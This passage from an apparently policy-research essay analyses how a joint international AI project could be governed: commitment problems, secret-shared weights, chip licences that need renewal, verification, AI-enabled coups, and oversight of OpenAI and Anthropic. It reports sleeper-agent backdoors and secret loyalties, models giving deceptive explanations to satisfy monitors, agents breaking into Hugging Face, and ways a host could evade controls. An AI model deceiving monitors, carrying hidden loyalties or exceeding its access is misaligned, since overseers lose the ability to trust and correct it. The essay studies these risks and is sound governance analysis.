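Most of these designs depend on promises that would be carried out only after the project has succeeded, when the party that made the promise may no longer need the party that relied on it. In MacAskill's design, the consortium promises its smaller members profits and votes. In Bostrom's design, the host government promises not to seize the company. A joint project that followed a halt would have to promise China something in return for its consent.

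### Bargains with a party that is growing stronger

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon used it to explain why two rational governments might fight when both would prefer a settlement. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's share at 90% of this year's, so owning it forever is worth 10. One state is in decline, with a 50% chance of winning a war today but only a 10% chance from next year on. Each side loses 0.5 by fighting, and the winner keeps everything.

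Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5 to each state. Both would prefer a permanent equal split, which would be worth 5 to each. But next year the rising state could cut its offer to what the declining state would then expect from a war, which is 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.5. Even if the rising state gave up everything this year, the declining state would get only 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 by waiting, so it attacks now for the 4.5.

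Neither government in this example lies or misjudges the other. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it expects no invasion. In 1939, for instance, Stalin asked Finland for a few small islands, which he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more, and a war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism explains preventive wars, first strikes and quarrels over strategic territory. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies it to superintelligence and warns of a significant risk of war before any state has built one.

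Partners in a joint project face a similar choice, though they are more likely to stay out than to attack. Suppose the project's benefits are worth 100 and the host has promised its partners 48% of them. Once the project succeeds, the host could seize everything, but would lose 10 through reduced trade and unrest. That would leave it with 90, compared with 52 if it kept its promise. A host that cares only about the benefits will keep its promise only if it would lose more than 48 by seizing everything. If the partners see a one in four chance that it will keep its promise anyway, the promised 48 is worth only 12 to them, so they will contribute less than they would if they trusted the host.

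So the host also loses by being unable to bind itself. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away some sources of its new strength, much as European powers once let their rivals take compensating territory. In an AI project those sources are mostly chips, data centres and model weights. The available remedies work on the host's calculation in different ways:

| What the remedy relies on | Example | Effect on the host's choice |
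|---|---|---|
| Law and treaty | A pledge not to nationalise | Seizure costs more than 10 |
| Assets abroad | Half the data centres in partner countries | The host can seize less than 100 |
| Owners with a stake | Influential shareholders in the host country | Seizure costs more at home |
| Physical or cryptographic control | Data centres that stop without partners' consent | What the host seizes may not work |

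### Courts, shareholders and foreign soil

Law is the easiest remedy to adopt. If a court could make the host hand over the full 48 after a seizure, the host would be left with 42, less than the 52 it gets by keeping its promise. But if the host expects full enforcement only with probability *q*, seizure is worth 90 − 48*q*, which falls below 52 only when *q* is above 79%. Few partners would think a court that likely to succeed against a government with a superintelligence, especially since Congress can override a treaty.

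Bostrom suggests that companies could hold some of their intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries, taking inspiration from how oil and mining companies protect themselves in unstable countries. This would protect an AI model less well than a mine, because a mine stops producing when the engineers leave, while a government can copy a model and use it regardless of who legally owns it.

Shareholders can make it politically harder for a government to seize an AI company. American defence contractors gain similar protection by spreading their factories across politically important districts. Bostrom doubts that AI companies could easily do the same, because they employ few people relative to their value and may be blamed for job losses elsewhere, so he wants influential investors to defend them. But politicians listen to investors because they need money and support, and a government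 that could run its army, police and administration with AI would need much less of both.

Placing assets abroad does not depend on anyone's influence. In the example, the host would keep its promise if it could seize less than 62% of the project's value, since 62 − 10 = 52. MacAskill's plan puts half the data centres outside the United States. That would be enough if half the chips were worth half the project, but they could be worth much more. The host could get the whole model by seizing one copy of the weights, and it might need only enough chips to stay ahead of everyone else.

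The host could also use chips that never belonged to the project, because most of the world's AI computing capacity is American. Under MacAskill's plan, American companies would keep their own data centres for other work. If the host had a copy of the weights, it could run the model in those data centres. Placing the project's chips in partner countries therefore does little good unless the partners can also keep the host from copying the model.

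### Dividing a secret among nine states

MacAskill would encrypt the weights and distribute parts among the nine founding states, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought names Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard cryptographic method, as one way to do this.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three states should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random number, here 3, and writes down the line 7 + 3*x*. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Each state receives one point on the line:

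- At *x* = 1 the line gives 10, so the point is (1, 10).
- At *x* = 2 it gives 13, which becomes 2, so the point is (2, 2).
- At *x* = 3 it gives 16, which becomes 5, so the point is (3, 5).

The secret is the value at *x* = 0, and any two points are enough to find it. From (1, 10) to (2, 2) the value changes by −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so going back one step from 10 gives 10 − 3 = 7. From (2, 2) to (3, 5) the value rises by 3, so going back two steps from 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. From (1, 10) to (3, 5) the value changes by −5, which is 6 modulo 11, over two steps. That is 3 a step, which again gives 7.

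A state with only one point learns nothing about the secret. The state holding (1, 10) can draw a line through that point from every possible secret between 0 and 10. If the secret were 4, for instance, the line would be 4 + 6*x*. Because the slope was chosen at random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely.

To require six states instead of two, the founders would replace the line with a curve whose highest term is *x*<sup>5</sup>. Six points determine such a curve, but with only five, every secret is still possible. In practice, the founders would divide the short key that decrypts the weights, because the weights are enormous, and they would use a number far larger than 11.

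This protects stored weights very well. A thief would have to steal from six governments, and the host could not open the weights alone. An American negotiator might dislike that six of the other eight founders could open them without the United States. If four founders lost or destroyed their parts, nobody could ever open the weights.

But a model can't run while its weights are encrypted. Once six states agree to use it, the data centre has to decrypt the weights, and whoever controls the machines can copy them and then use the model without anyone's permission. Training creates the same opportunity earlier, because the new weights exist on the project's machines before anyone can encrypt them. Secret sharing can therefore protect a model stored between uses, but it is a poor way to control one that runs all day.

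Special chips might close this gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions the possibility of encrypting every copy of the weights so that only chips with certain security features could decrypt it. The partners would then have to trust the chips instead of the host. The paper lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems that such chips still face. This problem would be acute in an American project, because American companies design most of the chips and have to obey American law.

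### Permission that has to be renewed

Bostrom's scheme controls the use of the machines rather than access to the weights. Each of *M* countries gets a cryptographic key and uses it to send signed messages to the data centres at regular intervals. The data centres keep running as long as at least *N* valid messages arrive. They halt once *M* − *N* + 1 countries stop sending.

The project needs messages from four of the nine states to keep running, so at least six must withhold theirs to halt it. If the United States is one of the nine and always sends its message, it needs only three loyal partners, such as Britain, Canada and Australia, to keep the project running.

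The founders could require more messages, which would let smaller groups halt the project. It would also make blackmail easier and accidents more common. Suppose each state has a 5% chance of failing to send its message in any period, because of a broken cable or a government in chaos, and these failures are independent:

| Messages required | States needed to halt the project | Chance of an accidental halt per period |
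|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.06% |
| 8 | 2 | 7% |
| 9 | 1 | 37% |

Requiring six messages looks like a better compromise than requiring four if the aim is to restrain the host. Four partners could then stop the project, and accidents would still be rare.

The scheme's main strength is that partners can halt the project by doing nothing. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that someone has shielded and disconnected from the internet. If the chips instead need fresh permission to keep running, a host that disconnects them also prevents them from receiving it.

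A host that controls the building could bypass a device that only switched off the power, so the check has to be inside the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that work like temporary passwords, each unlocking a fixed amount of computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting governments or an international body refuse to renew such licences, so that they could pause AI development.

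Petrie's version puts thousands of small security circuits in every chip, each controlling an essential operation. A circuit generates a random number and sends it to the authorities, who sign it and send it back. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations, which shrinks with each one and starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Because each request uses a new random number, nobody can reuse an old permission. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, but an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the working parts beside them.

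Petrie designed this mainly to stop a secret private project with a budget of around $1 billion, and treats defending against a government with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious goal. A host government trying to seize a joint project would have that access, and perhaps influence over the designers too. Inspectors could check the final design and take apart a sample of the finished chips, but the millions of chips already in use would still lack the circuits. The project's own AI might also find a flaw in the cryptography. Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of circuit, including some that don't use cryptography.

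The signing keys need protection too. Anyone who stole them could approve anything, and destroying them would permanently disable the chips. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, requiring several independent parties to sign together, and issuing licences that last for days so that a brief network failure doesn't stop the chips. But with longer licences, a host that had just renewed would have days to act before the partners' refusal took effect.

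### Switches, and chips that each state can destroy

MacAskill's plan also gives the leaders of all the founding states access to switches that can shut down the data centres, in case the United States tries to take full control after AGI. The plan does not specify whether one leader could use them alone. If one could, New Zealand could stop the project, and any founder could threaten to do so to win an unrelated concession. If several leaders had to agree, the arrangement would resemble Bostrom's but be easier to defeat, because a host planning a seizure could disconnect the switches first.

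Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept such switches, and offers a milder variant from Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. No small state could then threaten to shut down the entire project, and the United States would keep its share whatever the others did.

The threat would be correspondingly weaker. Suppose the eight partners owned half the chips and destroyed them all. If computing power doubles every six months, the host would replace the lost capacity in about six months. If the partners owned only 22%, which is their share of the founders' investment, that would take just over two months. Either delay could matter during an intelligence explosion, but the host would still have the weights and most of its researchers.

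The partners would also find it hard to threaten destruction over a small breach. If the host cut their benefits from 48 to 40, they would have to give up the remaining 40 to protest the loss of 8. They would probably put up with the cut, and the host could try again the next year. They would lose much less by withholding renewal messages for a week, and they could resume them once the host backed down. Bostrom's scheme is better suited to countering the gradual breaches a cautious host would prefer, provided the hardware works.

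### Noticing a breach in time

The partners can use their keys only if they learn of a breach while the keys still matter. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how much time a country would have. Its model concerns a pause between two rivals, but partners in a joint project would face the same difficulty.

In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret project would take less time the later it started. A project started one year into the pause would need 8.6 months, and one started after two years would need 5.7. If inspectors took ten months to discover a violation, they would find a project started at the beginning of the pause before it caught up, but not one started a year later.

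Imperfect inspection can deter cheating. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating if the other doesn't respond, and 1 for cheating if the other finds out in time and resumes its own programme. With a 32% chance of timely discovery, the expected payoff from cheating is about 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5, no more than from keeping the agreement. A government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, which is alarming if success means permanent control.

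As the time to respond shrinks, the countries have to pay for more intensive monitoring, until it costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Under Gan's assumptions this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. Gan invented the payoffs, so the months are illustrative, but the same trend is plausible for a joint project, because the faster its AI improves, the sooner its partners have to notice a breach.

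Countries must also want to respond when a promise is broken. In Gan's model the injured country has a reason to, because it can resume its own programme and recover part of its position. Most of MacAskill's founders would have no frontier programme to resume. They could stop the project, but they would lose its products, and several of them depend on the United States for their defence. A threat from six such governments is therefore much less certain to be carried out than a count of their keys suggests.

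### What inspectors could see

Baker and colleagues draw on published research and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent ways for states to check on large AI projects. Chips could record what they do, devices on cables could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use. The other three methods are whistleblowing, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. The methods that rely on people could provide some assurance fairly soon, but those that rely on hardware could probably be circumvented until researchers had made substantial progress.

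In the meantime, inspectors can do some of the verification in person. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. Such access is easier to arrange in a joint project than under a treaty between rivals, since partners can put their own engineers on the staff. Governments may still resist inspections. Finke notes that states accepted nuclear inspections, even though these limited their sovereignty, because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war.

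Inspectors can watch only the places they know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling what known facilities do, making sure new chips go to known facilities, and finding hidden facilities. They reviewed eight proposals and found that these focused mostly on known facilities. They expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a violation.

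Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but its catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work.

Small sites are much harder to find than large ones, mainly because their cooling is less conspicuous. A facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, so satellites can usually spot it. A facility with 1,000 chips needs the kind of cooling found on an ordinary hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. A government that tried to hide its facility could conceal a larger one than these figures suggest,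 and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

A site at the upper end of that range would be a serious rival. A training run as large as the biggest of 2026 would take about 32 years on 1,000 hidden chips, more than three years on 10,000, and less than four months on 100,000.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train a model on 100,000 chips under the sea to avoid detection, but at great cost and with long delays, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs by hand. Such a site would make sense only for an owner who valued secrecy above everything else. Underwater microphones and small unmanned submarines could help find it, especially if the treaty's parties agreed in advance where to place them.

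All these estimates assume that the secret project has to train its own model. A host that had copied the joint project's weights could skip training and immediately use the copy to do research with far fewer chips. Its partners could then have trouble finding the facility, which might look like a supermarket.

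## Holding the people in charge to account

A host government that wanted to copy a joint project's weights would need people to carry out the order, and those people could refuse, resign or call a journalist. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, letting the head of an AI project, or a president with a few allies, seize control of a country.

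### How a few people could take over

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, and coups often fail because too many of these people refuse to help. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI doing this work would obey whoever controlled its instructions, so a president who had replaced 10,000 officials with AI would no longer need their cooperation to carry out an illegal order.

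The head of an AI company has no army, but the company might supply AI to one. Insiders could give that AI a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. It would work normally for its buyers until it had a chance to help that person or group. If AI did most of the research on new models, a model with a secret loyalty could also pass it on to its successors, and only a handful of people might ever know.

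Researchers can already give models hidden goals. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described how Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was building a version of Claude in 2023 with a public goal of being helpful and a private goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether ordinary training would remove the private goal. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Hubinger wrote with colleagues, reported that safety training often failed to remove hidden behaviour of this kind. Some of the models in the study wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses when told it was 2024.

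Whether outsiders can find a model's hidden goal depends on what they are allowed to examine. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which four teams searched a model for a hidden goal. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the team that could only question the model did not.

A group with exclusive access to the strongest systems might not need to hide anything in them. It could use them to do the work of thousands of skilled hackers, strategists and weapons designers, while everyone who might resist would have weaker models.

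### What one project makes easier

A merger would give one project exclusive access almost automatically. It would also make secret loyalties easier to hide, as Forethought argues in its case against centralising. Suppose each independent laboratory had a 30% chance of finding a secret loyalty in a model that the army was about to install. The chance that at least one of four laboratories would find it is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76%. But the laboratories would need to be able to examine the model. At present, rivals can only question each other's released models, and the unsuccessful team in Anthropic's experiment was limited in the same way.

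Competition does much less to stop a government from replacing its staff with obedient AI. A president could buy from whichever company set the fewest conditions. When Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop one of its principles, the Pentagon still had other suppliers. Having several projects doesn't rule out the other dangers either, because one disloyal supplier to the army may be enough, and every company has exclusive access to its best model before release.

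### OpenAI's foundation

The leading companies already have bodies that are supposed to restrain their leaders. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still controls it. In October 2025 the company completed a restructuring that removed the limits on investors' returns. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), an agreement with regulators left the nonprofit's board in charge but made it easier for investors and the company to profit.

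The Foundation received 26% of OpenAI's shares. Microsoft has 27%, but only the Foundation appoints the company's directors, as Pritchard (2026) explains in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*. Under the agreement, the Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards and stop the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only its mission when they decide on safety. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can hold OpenAI to these terms. However, the Foundation's own directors choose their successors without any outside vote.

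The main weakness is that many of the same people sit on both the OpenAI Foundation's board and the company's. Bret Taylor chairs both (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026). *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY joined OpenAI's "boards", in the plural, in July 2026. The agreement requires only two of the Foundation's directors, including the head of the safety committee, to stay off the company's board.

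The Foundation also has a lot of money at stake. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on its wealth. If nearly all of that is OpenAI stock, a pause that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the Foundation about $17 billion. In March it promised $1 billion in grants for the following year.

An earlier OpenAI board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. The employees were supporting the chief executive, but they could also threaten to resign to support a board or resist an illegal order. In a company where AI did nearly all the work, that threat would have little effect, and the outcome would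 depend on who controlled the computers.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic lets the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have less to gain financially from the company's success, elect most of its board. Vox reported in 2023 that the founders were handing control of the board to these experts, whose financial benefit from the company's success would be limited. According to Anthropic's description that year, the trustees have no financial interest in the company, choose their successors, and elect a number of directors that grows over time.

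The trust has no veto over a particular model or training run. Trustees who thought a project too dangerous would have to replace directors, and the new directors would have to overrule the managers. That could take weeks, whereas OpenAI's safety committee could in principle stop a release much sooner.

According to the 2023 description, stockholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. The flotation in November 2026 affected who could form that majority, because the founders' single Class F share has 50.1% of the votes on most questions. If the old rule still applies and the share counts towards it, other investors, including those who care only about profit, cannot weaken the trust unless the founders agree. But if the rule required 75%, the founders, whose company the trust is supposed to oversee, could weaken it themselves with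 only about half of the remaining votes, and they already hold some of those.

### Assessors inside the companies

Trustees and directors get most of their information from managers. Since autumn 2026, both companies have also let outsiders examine them directly. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open during the talks.

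Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators station in the largest banks. The comparison is too generous, because a bank cannot choose its examiner, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR there. Anthropic's other assessors have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs permission to publish.

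OpenAI's Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms, which are much narrower than Altman's promise. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay a report.

| Assessor | What it can examine | Limits on what it can publish |
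|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Nearly everything Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and approved staff, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
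| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo's rules on conversations with OpenAI staff matter most for holding leaders to account. If an employee told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found separate evidence. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. Employees who are not on the approved list may contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces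 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

These assessments could still find dangerous behaviour that OpenAI has missed, but they concentrate on the models. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR may publish its views on Anthropic's practices as well as its models, so it has a better chance of catching a leader who breaks the rules.

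Even with full access, a few assessors would have far too much to read. Two METR employees and another researcher investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An assessor who uses the company's own AI to search its records would also depend on a system that might have a secret loyalty.

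### Models that never go on sale

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had internal models far more powerful than the ones they sold. The report, summarised in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Some of the most advanced models gave deceptive explanations that would satisfy human monitors. Many employees thought the models too dangerous to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Others were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

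Such a decision might protect the public from misuse, but it would also give the company exclusive access. The longer the company used its best model for research without releasing it, the further it could move ahead of everyone who might check on it. The model could also escape the company's control without being released. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to strengthen its security, a precaution that a rule about releases would not require.

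The federal early-access procedure from June does not cover a model that nobody plans to release. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but for such a model it would have to use its more general power to require safeguards.

A better rule would apply when a company starts a large training run or begins using a new model internally. Regular reviews could catch improvements between those moments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a similar exercise, in which METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, three doublings could happen between yearly reviews, but less than one between quarterly reviews.

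Politicians learned of these models from a news story. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar demanding that the public hear directly from the employees. Congress can summon those employees, but it would help if the companies had to tell Congress about such models in the first place.

### What a public project would need

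A government project would have no customers who could leave and no rivals eager to expose it. Secrecy could also keep the press and Congress from holding it to account. Its employees might go to prison for talking to reporters, and almost nobody in Congress knew what the original Manhattan Project was for. The project would need written rules to replace these checks, but a leader who wanted to seize power would try to appoint allies to every post that enforces those rules.

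The project could begin by publishing rules about what its AI must refuse to do for anyone, including the project's own leaders. The rules could forbid it to spy on legislators, for example, or to build a secret loyalty into another AI system. An AI that reliably followed such rules would act like a soldier who refuses an illegal order. But whoever appoints the engineers can have them train another version without the rules, so outsiders would have to check which model the project was running as well as read the published rules.

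Logs of how leaders use the strongest models would help to find any secret version of those models. The logs should include how much computing power each person uses, since a plot would probably need a lot of it. If the leader appointed the person who kept the logs, that person could delete entries or never read them, so the project should automatically send a copy to an office whose staff the leader cannot choose.

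Sensitive uses could also require several people's consent. Suppose five officials must approve a request, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing an improper one. An improper request would succeed only 3% of the time. If the leader chose all five and each had only a 10% chance of refusing, it would succeed 59% of the time. If the leader chose three such officials and the opposition in the legislature chose two who each had a 50% chance of refusing, it would succeed 18% of the time. The numbers are invented, but who appoints the officials seems to matter more than how many there are. The partner states' keys would follow the same principle, because each government would appoint its own keyholder.

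Hastings-Woodhouse finds gaps in American protection for whistleblowers. The law covers a contractor who reports "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger would be hard to prove for an AI that had not yet done any harm. It is also unclear whether the law protects employees who use an agency's internal channel for dissent. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believed speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. Employees should be able to take a complaint to opposition legislators as well as to their chain of command, because the leader may control the whole chain.

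A new law would also have to protect employees from being fired on a pretext. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz does not take a position on whether the firings were justified, but fears they will discourage others.

The expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would judge only whether a model was technically safe, so it would not be enough to stop a seizure of power. An obedient model could pass every test and still help its owner rig an election. Congress would need a separate body with an inspector general's power to demand records and other evidence to examine how leaders used the project.

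Such a body can be fragile. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September a federal judge found the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse suggests as a model for appointing the AI board.

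Courts are harder to fill quickly with allies, but they are slow and usually act after the damage is done. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, months after the Hugging Face break-in, over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in some 80 incidents. A judge could act sooner if the law required the project to get a warrant before using its AI against a citizen or a political party.

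Congress could also let the project's authority expire every six months unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to renew it. A leader with an ordinary majority would then need votes from the opposition, and could not get them by dismissing an inspector. The opposition could use this power to extract unrelated concessions, and a lapse at a bad moment might help a rival. These are real drawbacks, but a leader who needs only loyal votes to keep the project running faces hardly any check.

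The people in charge of an international project would be easier to hold to account, because no single leader would appoint everyone. Each member could choose its own inspectors and receive its own copy of the logs. This advantage would be smaller in a partnership where the United States made the decisions and ran security.

### Witnesses and spies

All these checks require more people to see the project's work, and each of them might be a spy. Suppose, as before, that each has a one in 1,000 chance of being a successful spy, and also a one in 100 chance of noticing and reporting an illegal plot:

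| People who see the most sensitive work | Chance of at least one spy | Chance that someone reports a plot |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% |

With these invented figures, 300 people would give most of the protection against a plot at a much lower risk of theft. The real numbers depend on whom the project hires. A leader who chose all 300 for loyalty would face fewer witnesses than the table suggests.

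A project can also be open about some things and secretive about others. It could publish the rules for the AI's conduct, the names of those who may change them and the results of most safety tests, since these would help a thief very little. Only cleared inspectors should see the weights and training methods, which would help a thief a great deal. The choice is harder when a test reveals a weakness that nobody has fixed. The project could tell legislators at once and the public after the repair, with a fixed deadline so that it could not postpone publication forever.

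As AI does more of the research, fewer people will need to see it. That would make the research easier to keep secure, but a project with 30 people left in the secure rooms would have lost most of the people who could witness misconduct. The project should keep more people there than the work requires, and let several independent bodies choose them.
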